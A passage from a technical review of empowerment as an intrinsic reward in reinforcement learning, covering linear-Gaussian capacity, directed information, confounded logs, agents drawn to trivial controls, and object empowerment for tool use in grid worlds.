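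In the example, the floors are at 0.38 and 2.62. The first 2.24 units of power all go to the cheap direction, and only then does the water reach the expensive one:

| Total power | Power in the cheap direction | Power in the expensive direction | Two-step empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.60 bits |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1.32 bits |
| 10 | 6.12 | 3.88 | 2.70 bits |
| 100 | 51.12 | 48.88 | 5.69 bits |

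At power 2, the same as for the two independent actions, the capacity is 1.32 bits. The best input is two pushes in the same direction, the first about 1.6 times as strong as the second, with a random overall size and sign. Apart from noise, this input produces only end states on a single line, which does not include position 1 at rest. The system needs two steps to be controllable, yet the input that achieves the two-step capacity uses only one of the two available directions. A fairly high capacity therefore does not prove that the agent can reach every state, or even that the best input uses every available direction.

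In some of the empowerment literature, including the survey by Salge and colleagues, the formula has gᵢ in place of gᵢ². *Maximum Shannon Capacity of Photonic Structures* (2024), a paper on optics, has the squared version. The difference may be only loose notation, but it matters to anyone who copies the formula. Without the squares, the example would have a capacity of 1.08 bits, which is impossible because independent actions already achieve 1.16 bits.

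### Where the noise enters

Quadrupling the noise variance has the same effect as dividing the power by four, so at power 2 it cuts the example's empowerment from 1.32 bits to 0.60, while the rank stays at 2. Rank and empowerment differ more when the velocity barely moves the position. If x′ = x + 0.01v, the rank is still 2, although reaching position 1 at rest now takes 20,000 units of energy. If the coupling is exactly zero, the rank drops to 1. At power 2, empowerment is 1.16 bits in both cases, with a difference of about 0.00001 bits.

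Empowerment also depends on how noisy each reading is. If the noise on the position reading in the original example has a variance of 0.01 instead of 1, empowerment at power 2 rises to 3.92 bits and the best input now uses both directions, even though the object and the pushes are the same. This dependence on sensor noise is the observability half of the generalisation that Jung and colleagues describe.

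Noise can also disturb the object itself. Suppose the readings are perfect but a random push of variance 1 accompanies each action. The system then amplifies the noise exactly as it amplifies the action, so after rescaling, every direction has a gain of 1. At power 2, empowerment is 1 bit for every horizon of two steps or more. It stays at 1 bit when the coupling is 0.01 and drops to 0.79 bits only when the coupling is exactly zero. With this kind of noise, empowerment depends on how many directions are controllable and not on how hard they are to control, much as the rank test does.

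In *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017) worked out the general linear case in continuous time. Their method combines the eigenvectors of the Gramian with an iterative form of water-filling. With perfect sensors and a fixed power limit, they found that capacity stays finite as the horizon grows, both in stable systems, where every disturbance dies away, and in systems where every disturbance grows. In a stable system, old inputs fade, so only recent inputs affect the final state. When every disturbance grows, the effects of old inputs grow too, but so do the effects of old noise.

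### Linear approximations of nonlinear systems

In a linear system G doesn't depend on the starting state, so empowerment is the same everywhere and an agent has no reason to prefer one state to another. Differences between states come from nonlinearity. The usual approximation replaces the true dynamics f near each state s with a straight-line version:

f(s, a) ≈ f(s, 0) + G(s)a.

G(s) contains the derivatives of the final state with respect to each action, and water-filling gives a value for each s.

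The standard test case is a pendulum with a weak motor. *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2020) writes out the matrix that relates the motor's pushes over three steps to the pendulum's final state. Only the entry for the first push's effect on the final angular velocity depends on the current state. It contains the cosine of the angle from upright, so gravity adds to an early push when the pendulum is near the top and works against it when the pendulum hangs down. Empowerment is therefore highest at the top, where an engineer would usually want the pendulum.

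Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, take the derivatives along the path the system would follow with no control. Their agent looked only half a second ahead and moved towards higher empowerment, yet it swung a pendulum up in about 13 seconds and balanced it. The same method balanced a pole on a cart and a double pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint. They restrict the agent to weak actions, partly because the approximation requires it and partly because a strong agent could force the pendulum upright. They also add noise to the final reading, because the dynamics amplify any noise that passes through them as much as they amplify the action, which distorts comparisons between states.

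Both calculations above start from known equations, but Zhao and colleagues learn G(s) from recorded transitions, building on an approach from *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019). One neural network encodes the observations, another encodes the action sequences, and a third outputs a matrix for each encoded state. Training adjusts all three so that multiplying the matrix by the encoded actions predicts the encoded final state. The program then calculates empowerment by water-filling and gives it to a reinforcement learner as a reward. The learner balanced a pendulum from 64-by-64-pixel images, and it kept a simulated one-legged hopper standing with a horizon of 64 steps. In another test, a learner in a box with two tunnels to a goal was also rewarded for reaching the goal. It chose the wider but longer tunnel more often as the weight on empowerment rose.

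These results show that the estimate is useful for stabilisation, but they are weaker evidence that the estimated number of bits is accurate. The "ground truth" map for the pendulum is the three-step linear approximation around zero action, so a good match confirms only that the network has recovered that approximation. The power limit and the noise also apply to encoded quantities, so an encoder that doubled the scale of its outputs would change the number of bits without changing what the agent can do.

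### Where the approximation fails

A derivative at zero describes only small actions. Suppose an agent stands a short distance from a box. Actions close to zero don't reach the box, so the derivative of the box's position is zero. Under the approximation, the agent therefore has no control over the box, even if a slightly larger action would push it across the room. Salge and colleagues consider this a particular loss because the original measure is good at detecting when new options suddenly appear. Longer time steps let the agent look further ahead, but the researchers report that the linear model then fits less well.

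A linear model can also overestimate empowerment. If a motor saturates so its effect stays between −1 and 1, a reading with unit noise can carry at most 0.5 bits about the action, but a linear model with a gain of 1 gives 3.33 bits at power 100.

The choice of power P can reverse the ranking of two states. Suppose one state has a single controllable direction with g² = 4, and another has two directions with g² = 1.5 each. At power 0.5, the first state scores 0.79 bits and the second 0.46. At power 10, the first scores 2.68 bits and the second 3.09. Salge and colleagues found such a reversal in the pendulum, where raising the power created a new ridge of high empowerment around the hanging position, and some of their agents stayed there. Part of this effect is real, since a stronger motor depends less on gravity. But real motors usually have a hard limit on each action, whereas Salge and colleagues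 limited the average squared action because that makes the calculation tractable.

Linearising around zero action also causes problems for systems that fall over when they do nothing. Chung, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Empowerment and Predictive Control*, linearise around a planned sequence of actions and search for the plan with the highest value. This value depends on both the state and the plan, so it is not the empowerment of the state alone. Their simulated hopper got up after a fall and settled into a crouch, which scored higher than standing straight. A standard controller, which linearises around zero action, failed to stabilise the hopper. The two controllers also choose their actions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the linearisation.

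Chung and colleagues also tested pendulums that started hanging down, with a reward only for being upright. That reward alone never produced a successful swing-up. With one of their four search methods, empowerment alone kept a single pendulum upright 49 per cent of the time, a pole on a cart 81 per cent and a double pendulum 0 per cent. Adding the reward raised these figures to 78, 100 and 86 per cent. Performance depended heavily on the horizon, and longer horizons were not always better. They suggest that higher-dimensional systems will need estimators that don't assume a linear channel with Gaussian noise.

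## Effects the environment causes or carries

Actions and states can share information because the actions influenced the states, the states influenced the actions, or something else influenced both. Empowerment is supposed to count only the influence of actions on later states. The open-loop measure isolates this influence by fixing the actions in advance, so that nothing in the environment can affect them. Isolating it is harder when the agent reacts to what it sees, or when a researcher has only a record of what an agent did.

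### Noise and delay

Exogenous noise is random change that the agent can't influence. In an open grid cell with four actions, empowerment is 2 bits. Suppose that one time in five, a gust of wind replaces the agent's move with a move to a random neighbouring cell. The agent then reaches the cell it chose 85 per cent of the time, because some gusts blow it the right way, and its empowerment falls to 1.15 bits. If gusts replace half of the moves, empowerment is 0.45 bits.

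Noise lowers the value only if it obscures the results of actions. A sign that flashes at random beside the grid makes the next reading less predictable, but it adds the same amount to H(S′|s) and H(S′|A,s), so their difference does not change.

A sensor that reports the noise can restore the full value without giving the agent any more control. Suppose a hidden coin toss decides whether a lamp switch works normally or in reverse. The lamp alone carries 0 bits about the switch. If the sensor also shows the coin after the agent has set the switch, the lamp and coin together carry 1 bit, because an observer can work out the switch's position from them. The agent still can't choose whether the lamp is on. A high value shows that an observer could infer the action from the results, which is not quite the same as the agent being able to pick the result it wants.

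The environment can also carry an effect until a sensor detects it, as with the email scheduled for tomorrow. Suppose an agent sends an on or off signal through a line of four relays. Each relay takes one step to pass the signal on, and the only sensor is at the far end. Empowerment is 0 at horizons of one to three steps and 1 bit from four steps on. The relays carry the signal, but the final reading depends on the agent's choice, so it is right to credit the agent with the whole bit. If each relay reverses the signal one time in ten, the line's capacity falls to 0.12 bits.

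Later dynamics can hide an effect that mattered at the time, so a late measurement that carries no information about an earlier signal is weak evidence that the signal did nothing. *Action-Directed Information for Distributed Control and Agentic Interaction* (Dubnov, 2026) simulated a four-limbed walker in which each limb received sensor messages either from itself or from the other three. After one limb failed and central control dropped out, messages from the other limbs improved predictions of a limb's next action by 2.28 bits on average. They also kept the walker closer to its route, at an average distance of 1.61 with these messages and 2.40 without them. But including the messages did not consistently improve a model's predictions of the walker's later error. The 2.28-bit estimate is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2.32 across training runs, but the improvement in walking doesn't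 depend on it.

### A robot that copies cards

Belikov describes a case where the agent seems to be in control even though the environment alone determines the outcome. A dealer draws k cards, each red or black at random, and stacks them on a table. After each card, the robot waves left for red and right for black. At the end, anyone who looks through the stack can work out every wave the robot made.

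Comparing the sequence of actions with the final state gives

H(actions|s₀) − H(actions|final state, s₀) = k − 0 = k bits.

The robot had no effect on the cards. If it had fixed its waves in advance, they would have matched the cards only by luck, and the mutual information would have been zero. The k bits appear because the robot was reacting to the cards, while the formula is suitable only for actions fixed in advance.

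Belikov calls this the marginal objective and compares it with a causal one, which replaces the first term with

Σ H(Aₜ | S₀,…,Sₜ, A₀,…,Aₜ₋₁).

This adds up the uncertainty that an observer who has seen everything the robot has seen would have about each action just before the robot takes it. Once the card is on the table, that observer knows which way the robot will wave. The sum is therefore zero, and the score is correctly zero too.

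The causal objective can also be negative. Suppose the dealer takes each card away after showing it, so the table is empty at the end. The first term is still zero, but an observer who sees only the empty table has to guess every wave, so the second term is k and the score is −k. Belikov's version has one card and scores −1. Mutual information is never negative, so the causal objective can't be a mutual information.

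The score is negative because the first term uses everything the robot saw on the way, while the second uses only the final state. If the second term also used the states on the way, it too would be zero here. The causal objective would then equal directed information, which is never negative.

### Directed information

Imagine someone who watches the states one at a time. At each step, ask how much better this person could predict the next state if they also knew the actions taken so far. Directed information is the total over all the steps:

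I(A₀,…,Aₙ₋₁ → S₁,…,Sₙ | s₀) = Σ I(A₀,…,Aₜ₋₁; Sₜ | S₁,…,Sₜ₋₁, s₀), for t = 1 to n.

Ordinary mutual information between the same sequences has a similar expansion, but every term includes all n actions, even those that come after Sₜ, which directed information leaves out. In the card game, these later actions supply all k bits of the mutual information, because the wave that follows a card reveals its colour.

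James Massey gave directed information its present form in 1990, building on work by Hans Marko on two-way communication. According to Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, Massey also proposed a conservation law: the mutual information between two sequences is the directed information one way plus the directed information the other way. Here the part running from states to actions is

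Σ I(S₁,…,Sₜ; Aₜ | A₀,…,Aₜ₋₁, s₀).

For the copying robot, this part is k bits and the part from actions to states is zero. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses "plasticity" for the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. In these terms, the robot in the card game has k bits of plasticity and no influence on states.

The table compares the three measures. In the last two rows, the robot has a notebook, which is part of the final state.

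| What the robot does | What remains at the end | Marginal objective | Causal objective | Directed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waves to match each card | Cards | k bits | 0 | 0 |
| Waves to match each card | Nothing | 0 | −k | 0 |
| Writes down each card's colour | Cards and notebook | k bits | 0 | 0 |
| Writes "red" or "black" at random | Cards and notebook | k bits | k bits | k bits |

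The robot in the third row made the marks in the notebook, but it scores zero because directed information under a given policy is a form of effective empowerment, and this policy gives the robot no choice about what to write. Its potential empowerment is at least k bits.

Directed information is also only as reliable as the recorded order of events. Dubnov warns that researchers have to specify the timing before calculating anything. If a log puts each card and the matching wave in the same row, an analyst who assumes the wave came first will get k bits from actions to states.

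Transfer entropy, a related measure, usually covers a limited number of past steps. With a three-step window, it would miss the signal that takes four steps to pass through the relays. Directed information would include that signal because each of its terms contains every action so far.

### What feedback adds

The natural next step is to maximise directed information over all policies that can react to what has happened so far. This is closed-loop empowerment:

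Cₙ(s) = max over reactive policies of I(A₀,…,Aₙ₋₁ → S₁,…,Sₙ | s).

*A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) credits Capdepuy's 2011 work with the idea, which lets the agent react and replaces mutual information with directed information. The first change requires the second because, under mutual information, a reactive agent that copied cards in the card game would count as controlling them.

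Closed-loop empowerment is at least as large as either of the open-loop values:

Eₙ(s) ≤ Tₙ(s) ≤ Cₙ(s).

The first inequality, between n-step and trajectory empowerment, appeared in the discussion of horizons. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues explain the second. A fixed sequence of actions is a policy whose actions don't depend on observations, so the closed-loop maximum covers every open-loop choice. When actions don't depend on states, no information flows from states to actions, and directed information equals mutual information.

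A keypad example shows how far apart the three values can be. A screen shows a random digit, and the agent presses one of ten keys. The screen then goes blank, and a door opens only if the key matches the digit. The final reading shows only whether the door is open.

- End-state empowerment is 0, because any key chosen in advance opens the door one time in ten.
- Trajectory empowerment is 0.47 bits. The observer also sees the digit, and can tell from the door whether the agent pressed that particular key. The best an agent can do without looking is to choose among the keys evenly.
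- Closed-loop empowerment is 1 bit. The agent reads the digit and decides whether to open the door.

If the digit were always the same, all three values would be 1 bit, since an agent that already knows the digit doesn't need to look. In general, feedback doesn't increase trajectory empowerment in a deterministic world, because the agent can predict everything it would see.

Tiomkin, Salge and Polani (2025), in *Process empowerment for robust intrinsic motivation*, used a grid they call the Windy Bridge to test the value of feedback. A narrow bridge three cells long connects a cramped area on the left with a large open area on the right. The bridge has water on both sides, and an agent that falls in can never act again. At each step, the wind has a fixed chance of moving the agent to a random neighbouring cell.

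Open-loop empowerment falls as the agent approaches the middle of the bridge, because a sequence of moves fixed in advance can't correct for a gust and often ends in the water. An agent that always moves towards higher open-loop empowerment therefore stays on the left. Empowerment with feedback rises steadily across the bridge, so an agent that followed it would cross. Averaged over the whole grid, the two values are identical without wind. As the wind gets stronger, both averages fall and the gap between them grows.

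In two further tests, Tiomkin and colleagues combined empowerment with a simple existing plan. One plan moved the agent right along a hallway, ignoring a horseshoe-shaped obstacle. Without noise, both open-loop and closed-loop empowerment steered the agent round the obstacle. At a noise level of 0.2, only closed-loop empowerment did. The other plan drove the agent round a racetrack but occasionally pushed it off the track. At a noise level of 0.25, open-loop empowerment failed almost completely, while closed-loop empowerment kept the agent on the track. These are small grids designed to show the difference, so they don't indicate how often feedback matters elsewhere.

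The quantity they calculate is not directed information, though. Process empowerment is

max over reactive policies of I(Sₙ; A₀,…,Aₙ₋₁, S₁,…,Sₙ₋₁ | s).

The measure includes the intermediate states alongside the actions, so it also counts the information those states give about the final one. Tiomkin and colleagues acknowledge that this includes the effects of noise. On the slippery floor described earlier, where every move goes to a random neighbour, two-step process empowerment is 1 bit even though the agent's actions make no difference. Knowing the agent's position after one step reduces the uncertainty about its final position from 3 bits to 2. The problem is worse in the card game, where a robot that merely watches the cards gets k bits.

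The gap between the two curves on the Windy Bridge therefore reflects both the benefit of reacting and the fact that where the agent is blown helps predict where it ends up. The agent's success in the hallway and on the racetrack is better evidence that feedback helps than the number of bits is.

Tiomkin and colleagues suggest a purer version that leaves the intermediate states out of the logarithm but still lets the agent react to them. They did not use it because they had no ready algorithm. Read literally, that version is the ordinary mutual information between a reactive agent's actions and the final state. This is Belikov's marginal objective, so the copying robot would score k bits again. Directed information avoids both problems. For cases with few actions and readings, Tsur and colleagues describe an iterative algorithm that maximises it by narrowing the gap between an upper and a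 lower bound.

### Hidden goals in logged data

So far the actions and the states could only influence each other. Tsur and colleagues give an example in which a third variable Z sets both X and Y. X and Y always match, so each predicts the other perfectly. But if an experimenter sets X by hand, Y doesn't change.

An agent's goal can serve as Z. The following case extends that example and is not a published result. Suppose a user tosses a coin to choose between tea and coffee, then privately tells an agent which to order. The agent displays the drink's name on a screen that nobody reads, then orders the drink, which arrives. A log records the displayed name, the order and the drink, but not the instruction.

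In this log, the announcement carries 1 bit about the drink. It had no effect, because if someone had changed the words on the screen, the same drink would have arrived. Directed information doesn't solve the problem. For the two actions together it gives 1 bit, which is correct, since the order does determine the drink. But splitting that bit between the actions in the order they happened gives

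I(announcement; drink) + I(order; drink | announcement) = 1 + 0,

so the announcement gets all the credit and the order gets none.

Suppose a second agent has no instructions. It announces a drink at random, reads its own announcement and orders that drink. This time the announcement determines the drink. The two agents produce logs with the same statistics, so no calculation on those logs alone can tell the agents apart.

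An experiment could tell the two agents apart. If the researcher picks the announcement at random and then lets the agent continue, the first agent still orders what the user asked for, so the announcement carries 0 bits about the drink. The second agent orders whatever the screen shows, so the announcement still carries 1 bit. Salge and colleagues require this kind of intervention. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) makes a similar point about people. An ideal intervention comes from outside the system under study, while an agent's deliberate actions have causes of their own. The paper adds that deliberate actions are often close enough to interventions to reveal real causes, but the first agent's announcement is not.

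The alternative is to record the goal and account for it. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, explains that one can work out the effect of an action from passive observations if one also observes everything that directly influenced the action. In the drinks case, the formula is

P(drink | set announcement) = Σ P(drink | announcement, goal) P(goal), summed over goals.

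This needs examples of each announcement under each goal, and an agent that always does as it is told never provides them. There is no record of what happens when the goal is tea and the screen says "coffee". Occasional mistakes help. Suppose that the announcement and the order each depart from the instruction one time in ten, independently:

| Quantity | Agent that never departs from its goal | Agent that sometimes does |
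|---|---|---|
| Announcement and drink, goal unknown | 1 bit | 0.32 bits |
| Announcement and drink, goal known | 0 | 0 |
| Order and drink, goal known | 0 | 0.47 bits |
| Announcement and drink, announcement randomised | 0 | 0 |
| Order and drink, order randomised | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Conditioning on the goal removes the false bit in both columns. For the perfectly obedient agent, it also removes the real bit, because the order never varies once the goal is known. For the less reliable agent, the order scores 0.47 bits and the announcement scores zero, so we can now tell from the log which one matters. Raginsky's formula would recover the full channel from order to drink, which has a capacity of 1 bit.

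Randomising the agent's actions is the more dependable fix, because it doesn't require the researcher to know all the hidden causes. But it may be expensive or dangerous, because it makes the agent do things it would not otherwise do. Logs from language-model agents raise the same problem of hidden causes, since prompts and earlier reasoning often influence many actions at once.

### Attraction to trivial controls

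Removing false influence still leaves a lot of real influence over things that don't matter. In the last row of the notebook table, the robot writes down colours at random and scores the maximum on every measure. Belikov notes that with K symbols to choose from, it would score log₂ K bits per step, so an agent rewarded for its score might learn to fill notebooks with random symbols.

Belikov's main example is a switch with many settings. A dial with 1,024 positions gives an agent 10 bits of empowerment, five times as much as an open grid cell with four actions. The dial responds immediately and predictably, so an agent that seeks empowerment may stay and keep turning it. Belikov compares this to people who can't stop playing computer games. Agents rewarded for prediction errors instead get stuck watching sources of noise, which an empowerment-seeking agent would ignore. Two agents can also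 get stuck together if one sends random messages and the other reliably sends back a matching reply. The sender is then rewarded for the message's full information content, although neither agent achieves anything.

Belikov doubts that any change to the agent will fix this and proposes changing the environment instead. Each action would use energy. When energy ran low, the agent's movements would become noisy or some actions would stop working, and its empowerment would drop until it reached a place to recharge. An agent that looked far enough ahead would then have a reason to leave the dial occasionally.

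Noise alone might have to be severe to make the agent leave the dial. If exhaustion makes the dial land on a random position half the time, the dial still provides about 4 bits of empowerment, compared with 0.45 bits for walking with the same amount of noise. A tired agent would still prefer the dial at that moment. It would leave only if its reward gave future empowerment enough weight for the return to 10 bits to justify the trip.

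Belikov proposes experiments with energy limits but reports no results from them. The closest evidence comes from *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference*, which tested several kinds of agent on a five-by-five grid with food in two opposite corners. Each step used one unit of energy, and an agent that ran out could never move again. The food came and went at random, and an agent had to visit a corner to see whether it had any. Empowerment agents tended to stay near one food source, whereas agents rewarded for keeping their future paths varied went back and forth between the two. This world had no dial, so it wasn't a direct test, but the result suggests that an energy limit can keep an agent close to its food without making it explore. If the dial were next to the food, the agent would hardly need to leave the dial.

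Other agents might also make it harder for an agent to settle down with a toy, by disturbing the toy or competing for it. Belikov points out that this fails if the others are predictable, or if each agent ends up with its own toy. None of these remedies changes the measurement. A rested agent at the dial still has 10 bits of empowerment, and the only way to keep those bits out of the total is to exclude the dial from the sensor's output.

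## Tools and other indirect means of control

The remedy for the dial was to leave it out of the sensor's output. Research on tool use goes further and restricts the output to one object, such as a tree the agent might cut down. The measure then shows how much the agent can do to that object, with or without a tool.

A tool usually affects its target only after several actions. Suppose an agent walks to an axe, picks it up, carries it to a tree and swings it. Only the swing affects the tree, so a one-step measure assigns the agent no control over the tree until it is in position to swing. Picking up the axe matters only because it lets the agent cut the tree later. A sensor that reports the whole world would register the axe's new position, but it would do the same for a stick that can't cut the tree.

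### Object empowerment

Rasheed, Polani and Catenacci Volpi (2023), in *Leveraging Empowerment to Model Tool Use in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced object empowerment, and later work extended it to several tools. For a tool T and an object O, it is

Eₙ(T,O|s) = max over p(a₀,…,aₙ₋₁|s) of I(A₀,…,Aₙ₋₁; Oₙ|s).

Oₙ is the state of the object after n steps, such as the position of a can or whether a tree is still standing. The actions are limited to the agent's ordinary movements and those that use tool T. In a deterministic world, the value is still the logarithm of a count, but the count includes only the distinct states in which the agent can leave the object.

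The agent's unaided object empowerment is calculated by removing the tool's actions from the agent's set of actions. Rasheed and colleagues call a tool useful if it raises object empowerment above this baseline.

### An axe and a tree

Much of the later work uses MiniHack, a set of small grid worlds based on the game NetHack. The agent picks up a tool by stepping onto its cell. Using the tool then takes three actions: entering "apply", selecting the tool and choosing a direction. *Object Empowerment* (Rasheed, 2026), a doctoral thesis, maps object empowerment for one axe and one tree. The tree is either standing or destroyed, so object empowerment can't exceed 1 bit.

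If the agent already has the axe, the value is zero everywhere at horizons of one and two steps. At three steps, it is 1 bit in the four cells next to the tree. If the agent doesn't have the axe, the value is zero everywhere until the horizon reaches eight steps, when it becomes 1 bit only in the axe's own cell, because the agent needs five moves from there to get next to the tree and three actions to cut it down. At nine and ten steps, more cells around the axe reach 1 bit, but none exceeds it. A researcher who stopped at seven steps would conclude that an agent standing on the axe had no control over the tree.

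The eight-step figure depends partly on the game's controls. If MiniHack had a single command for chopping in a given direction, the axe would show up at horizon 6, even though the agent could eventually do the same things.

### The tool-object matrix

*Object Empowerment-Driven Tool Selection in Reinforcement Learning* (Rasheed, Polani and colleagues, 2025) compares tools using a matrix with a row for each tool and a column for each object. Each entry is the tool's object empowerment over that object, averaged over all states of the world. Their program selects the tool with the largest entry in the target object's column.

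One world contained a tree, a wall, an axe, a pickaxe, a tin opener and a key. At horizon 3, with the relevant tool in hand, the axe scored an average of 4.233 × 10⁻⁸ bits for the tree, and the pickaxe scored the same for the wall. All other combinations scored zero. The program therefore identified the right tool for each job, but the size of the averages alone would suggest that the axe was useless, even though an agent holding it beside the tree has a full bit of control.

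The averages are so small because almost every state is too far from the tree, but the exact figure is puzzling. The smallest non-zero value in this world is 1 bit, so an average of 4.233 × 10⁻⁸ requires at least 23.6 million states. Rasheed and colleagues say only that the world has more than 70,000. With 70,000 states, a single 1-bit state would give an average of 1.4 × 10⁻⁵, over 300 times higher.

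In a second world, the agent had to destroy a boulder and a door. A wand could destroy both from a distance, and an axe could destroy only the door. The wand had the highest average empowerment over the two objects together, so the program selected it. Empowerment with the wand varies by cell. At horizon 6, two cells score 2 bits because from there the agent can destroy neither object, either one, or both, which gives four outcomes. In some other cells, it has time to destroy either object but not both, which gives three outcomes and 1.58 bits.

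The matrix can also detect indirect effects. In a third world, the agent had to push a boulder that was behind a locked door. A key could open the door and an axe could break it. Neither tool acts on the boulder directly, but both have non-zero object empowerment over it from horizon 7, because they let the agent reach it.

Rasheed and colleagues say that an item with zero average object empowerment over every object is not a tool in that world. But a non-zero value doesn't prove that an item is a tool. The action set includes ordinary movements, so once the door is open, even a tin opener would have non-zero object empowerment over a boulder that the agent can push by itself. The 2023 paper's comparison with the unaided agent avoids this mistake.

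### A broom and a picker

A movable can gives more varied maps than a tree that falls once. Rasheed uses a ten-by-ten grid with an agent, a can and either a broom or a picker. The agent pushes the can by walking into it. It grips the tool automatically on reaching a cell next to it, and four extra actions let it swing the tool to any side of its body. The broom pushes the can one cell at a time, while the picker sticks to the can and lets the agent carry it or swing it round.

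When the picker starts next to the can, an agent beside the picker has 3 bits of object empowerment at horizon 1, because a single action can leave the can in any of eight places. An agent with the broom has 1 bit, the same as an agent pushing the can by hand. At horizons of 2, 5 and 8, the highest values are about 4.5, 6 and 6.5 bits on the picker's map and about 2, 4 and 6 bits on the broom's map.

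The horizon matters more when the tool starts five moves away from the can. The table gives the highest values in each area:

| Horizon | Near the can, on the broom's map | Near the broom | Near the picker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 1 bit | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 2 steps | 2 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| 5 steps | 4 bits | 2.6 bits | 5 bits |
| 8 steps | 6 bits | 5 bits | 6.3 bits |

At one or two steps, an agent that moved towards higher empowerment values would have no reason to fetch either tool. At five steps, it would do better near the picker than near the can, where the picker's map also shows 4 bits. The cells near the broom never have higher values than those near the can. Much longer horizons would make the difference less clear again, as in the ten-by-ten maze.

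Counting the whole state of the world would hide the difference between the tools. Rasheed and colleagues found the same one-step values for the broom and the picker, whether the can was near or far. Over longer horizons, the broom could score higher because an agent can leave the can in one place and take the broom to another, which allows more combinations of positions than the picker, which never releases the can.

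### Learning with object empowerment as a reward

The 2023 paper also tested object empowerment as an extra reward. An agent had to get the can into a bin and lost a point for each step it took. It started in a corridor, with the picker outside. Pushing the can by hand took at least 18 steps, while fetching the picker first took as few as 15. Rasheed repeated the comparison in the thesis and added a bonus for visiting rarely seen states. The table gives the average number of training episodes, over 10 runs, before an agent's performance came close to the best possible:

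| Extra reward | 2023 paper | 2026 thesis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37,438 | 37,200 |
| Bonus for rarely seen states | not tested | 17,692 |
| Object empowerment plus that bonus | not tested | 13,514 |
| Five-step empowerment over the whole state | 31,003 | 12,559 |
| Six-step object empowerment | 28,841 | 11,494 |

Object empowerment came first in both tests, but its saving compared with no extra reward grew from 23 per cent to 69 per cent. The increase in its weight from 0.07 to 0.1 may not explain the change, because whole-state empowerment improved almost as much with the same horizon and weight as before. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain. In both tests, the gap between the two kinds of empowerment was less than one standard deviation of the whole-state results. The experiments are good evidence that a reward for control speeds up learning in this task, but much weaker evidence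 that the control must be over the can.

In another task, the agent started with its tool in hand. Adding a reward for object empowerment reduced the average number of episodes needed to learn the task from 15,555 to 11,672 with the picker, and from 52,872 to 37,658 with the broom. The choice of tool mattered more than the reward, since agents with the picker and no extra reward learned in less than half as many episodes as rewarded agents with the broom. The picker also had higher average object empowerment at horizon 3, at 0.52 bits compared with 0.28 for the broom and 0.23 for the unaided agent.

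Agents in all three MiniHack worlds also learned faster with the reward, in learning curves averaged over 10 runs. In the world with the boulder and the door, agents without the reward often got stuck after learning to destroy only one of them. But the rewarded agents had a lot of help. The program calculates the reward from the game's true rules, and Rasheed and colleagues set the horizon by hand. For the axe, they used eight steps before the agent picked it up and three afterwards. For the wand, they started with five because that put the peak in the wand's cell. The reward therefore marked the location of the right tool, which the other agents had to find by trial and error.

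### Tuning the horizon and the weight

Rasheed returned to the corridor task and varied the horizon and the weight on the extra reward. At horizons of one and two steps, object empowerment brought no marked improvement because it drew agents straight to the can, sometimes without the picker. At six to eight steps, object empowerment was highest near the picker until the agent had the picker, and agents learned faster.

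Too much weight stopped agents from finishing. At horizon 1 and a weight of 0.4, the agent stayed next to the can and ignored the picker. At horizon 6 and a weight of 0.17, it fetched the picker and used it on the can, but then stayed near the can. With whole-state empowerment, agents with too much weight stayed beside the picker at every horizon, and the best weight fell as the horizon grew:

| Horizon | Peak whole-state value | Best weight | Weight that kept the agent by the picker |
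|---|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 3 bits | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 3 steps | 6 bits | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 5 steps | 7 bits | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 8 steps | 8.5 bits | 0.06 | 0.11 |

A longer horizon needs a smaller weight largely because it produces larger empowerment values, which are multiplied by the weight to give the agent's bonus. At the best weights, the agent receives 0.5 to 0.7 points per step in the most empowered cell. At the excessive weights, it receives 0.9 or more, which nearly cancels the one-point penalty for each step and leaves the agent little reason to finish the task. For object empowerment, the best weight varied less regularly, between 0.08 and 0.2.

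### Persistence, latency and reliability

Two tools with the same object empowerment can still differ in important ways. Rasheed proposes three further measures: persistence (how long a tool stays effective), latency (how quickly its effects appear), and reliability (how well it works under uncertainty).

The key and the axe from the locked-door world differ in how long they give the agent control over the door. In front of the closed door, each has 1 bit of object empowerment over the door at horizon 3, because the agent can clear the doorway or leave it blocked. The value stays at 1 bit after the agent uses the key, since the agent can close the door and open it again. It drops permanently to zero once the agent breaks the door with the axe.

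Trajectory empowerment over the door would also distinguish the key from the axe. If each complete use of a tool counts as one step and the agent has four chances to use it, the key allows 16 possible histories, or 4 bits, because the door can be open or closed after each chance. The axe allows five histories, or 2.32 bits, because the agent can break the door at one of the four chances or not at all. End-state empowerment is 1 bit for both tools.

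On the maps, a tool's latency is the shortest horizon at which its object empowerment rises above zero. For the axe and the tree, latency is three steps if the agent starts beside the tree with the axe in hand, and eight if it still has to pick up the axe. Latency therefore depends on the starting state as well as the tool. A value of zero at a given horizon rules out only effects the agent could produce within that time.

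A tool that sometimes fails gives an agent less capacity. Suppose the axe works nine times in ten. The tree always stays standing if the agent doesn't swing, and occasionally stays standing even if it does, so the capacity is 0.76 bits instead of 1. If the axe works only half the time, the capacity is 0.32 bits at horizon 3 but rises to 0.56 bits at horizon 6, because the agent has time for a second swing. A longer horizon can therefore make an unreliable tool look more reliable.

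### Agents that rebuild their surroundings

An agent can also gain control by changing its surroundings. Salge and colleagues studied this in 2014 with a block world inspired by the game Minecraft. Their agent could move, pick up or place blocks, and carry one block at a time. Before each turn, the program estimated the 15-step empowerment of the state that would follow each available action. It did this by trying 1,000 random sequences of 15 actions from that state and counting the different positions in which the agent ended up. The count left out the blocks' positions, so moving a block was worthwhile only if it could help the agent reach more positions.

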